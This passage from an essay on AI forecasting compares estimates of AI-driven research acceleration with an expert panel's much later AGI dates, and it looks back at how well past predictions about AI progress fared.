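- Models improve because developers use more computing and because they find better algorithms. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
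- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, making algorithms improve three times as fast with the same computing takes 3² = 9 times as much work. The range of two to three becomes four to nine.
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. She guesses that AI now has to make researchers about ten times as productive.

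Anthropic's staff informally estimated a factor of 12. Cotra writes that if progress continues to speed up further progress in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

All of this depends heavily on one measurement at one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the benchmark figure behind it was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4%. The group concluded that its model was wrong, but the error may instead be in the measurement. If the true acceleration were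 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, not 1.7.

Most of the other methods the group tried gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Several of them use METR's estimates or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Why an expert panel's date is more than twenty years later

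Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 from a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and other specialists, and 2047 from superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Combining the medians, which is a rough method, gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

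Some of the gap exists because the definitions differ. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to be good only at AI research, while the panel's AGI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The AGI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. An AI could have the required skills for years before it met these last three conditions.

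But these conditions can't explain most of the gap. The AI Futures Project's stronger milestone is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which requires more skill than the panel's AGI. The group thinks there may be an even chance of reaching it before 2028. The two forecasts are compatible only if AI companies would then take more than twenty years to bring down the price and persuade the panel.

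The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before METR's study and the mathematical results of the autumn. Some of its shorter-term forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey closed. Experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April, but METR already reported 3.1 hours on 8 May.

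Much of the difference already existed in forecasts made at about the same time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is narrower than the panel's AGI, but Kokotajlo expects AI that can automate AI research to improve quickly at everything else, and the panel's dates allow decades for that improvement. The two groups mostly disagree about what the same evidence implies, since evidence after the spring moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts by only a year or two and probably can't explain a gap of over twenty years.

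In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so past accuracy doesn't settle who is right. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found none especially reliable, but every group had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years. Repeated movement in one direction is a warning sign, because forecasters who expect to shorten their estimates next year ought to shorten them now.

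Some of this disagreement will end soon, because Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's study, estimated the chance of this at about 6%.

### Forecasts about how

Nearly all these questions ask whether or when AI will do something. Questions about how it will do it are harder to write, because the writer can list only methods people have already thought of, and somebody must later judge which method deserves the credit.

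Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023 are an exception, because he published his reasons. For MATH, he listed several possible sources of improvement, estimated how much each could add, and said he could easily imagine a total gain of 14 percentage points. The score rose by about 18 points, to 69.6%, when OpenAI trained GPT-4 further on mathematical text and step-by-step solutions. He expected larger models to help, and they did. He also expected gains from step-by-step reasoning, but mainly through better prompting of a finished model rather than training on worked solutions. He forgot that larger models usually also train on more data. For MMLU, he correctly predicted that most of the improvement would come from larger general-purpose models. He called his reasoning about MATH good but not great, which seems fair, although he was forecasting only a year ahead and choosing among techniques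 that researchers already used.

One reader of Christiano's post about the olympiad, who had helped judge a similar contest, expected AI to rely heavily on special-purpose software. An algebra program could solve the geometry problems by brute force, and another program could handle equations in whole numbers. Christiano agreed that most geometry problems would be easy for a machine. The reader's prediction was close to how Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard in 2024, with a dedicated geometry program and another that wrote proofs in Lean. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold using general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose instead.

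Economists have made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Erdil gives the example of the book *Prediction Machines*, whose title described the leading AI systems of the 2010s well. *Prediction Machines* forecast that AI would make prediction cheap, but did not foresee systems that write programs and essays. It was right about the mechanism, since a language model works by predicting the next token, but knowing the mechanism was not enough to forecast what such a model would be able to do.

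Broad predictions about where progress will come from have done better. In the 2021 debate, Christiano said that the AI that transforms the world would come from well-funded mainstream research, not from a neglected area of the field. He said a major application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded area would seriously challenge his view. So far the most capable systems have come from large language models, which have attracted more investment than any other kind of AI. Even the olympiad result, to which he had given the lower probability, fits this prediction, because the gold medals came from language models and not from automated theorem proving, where few people had worked.
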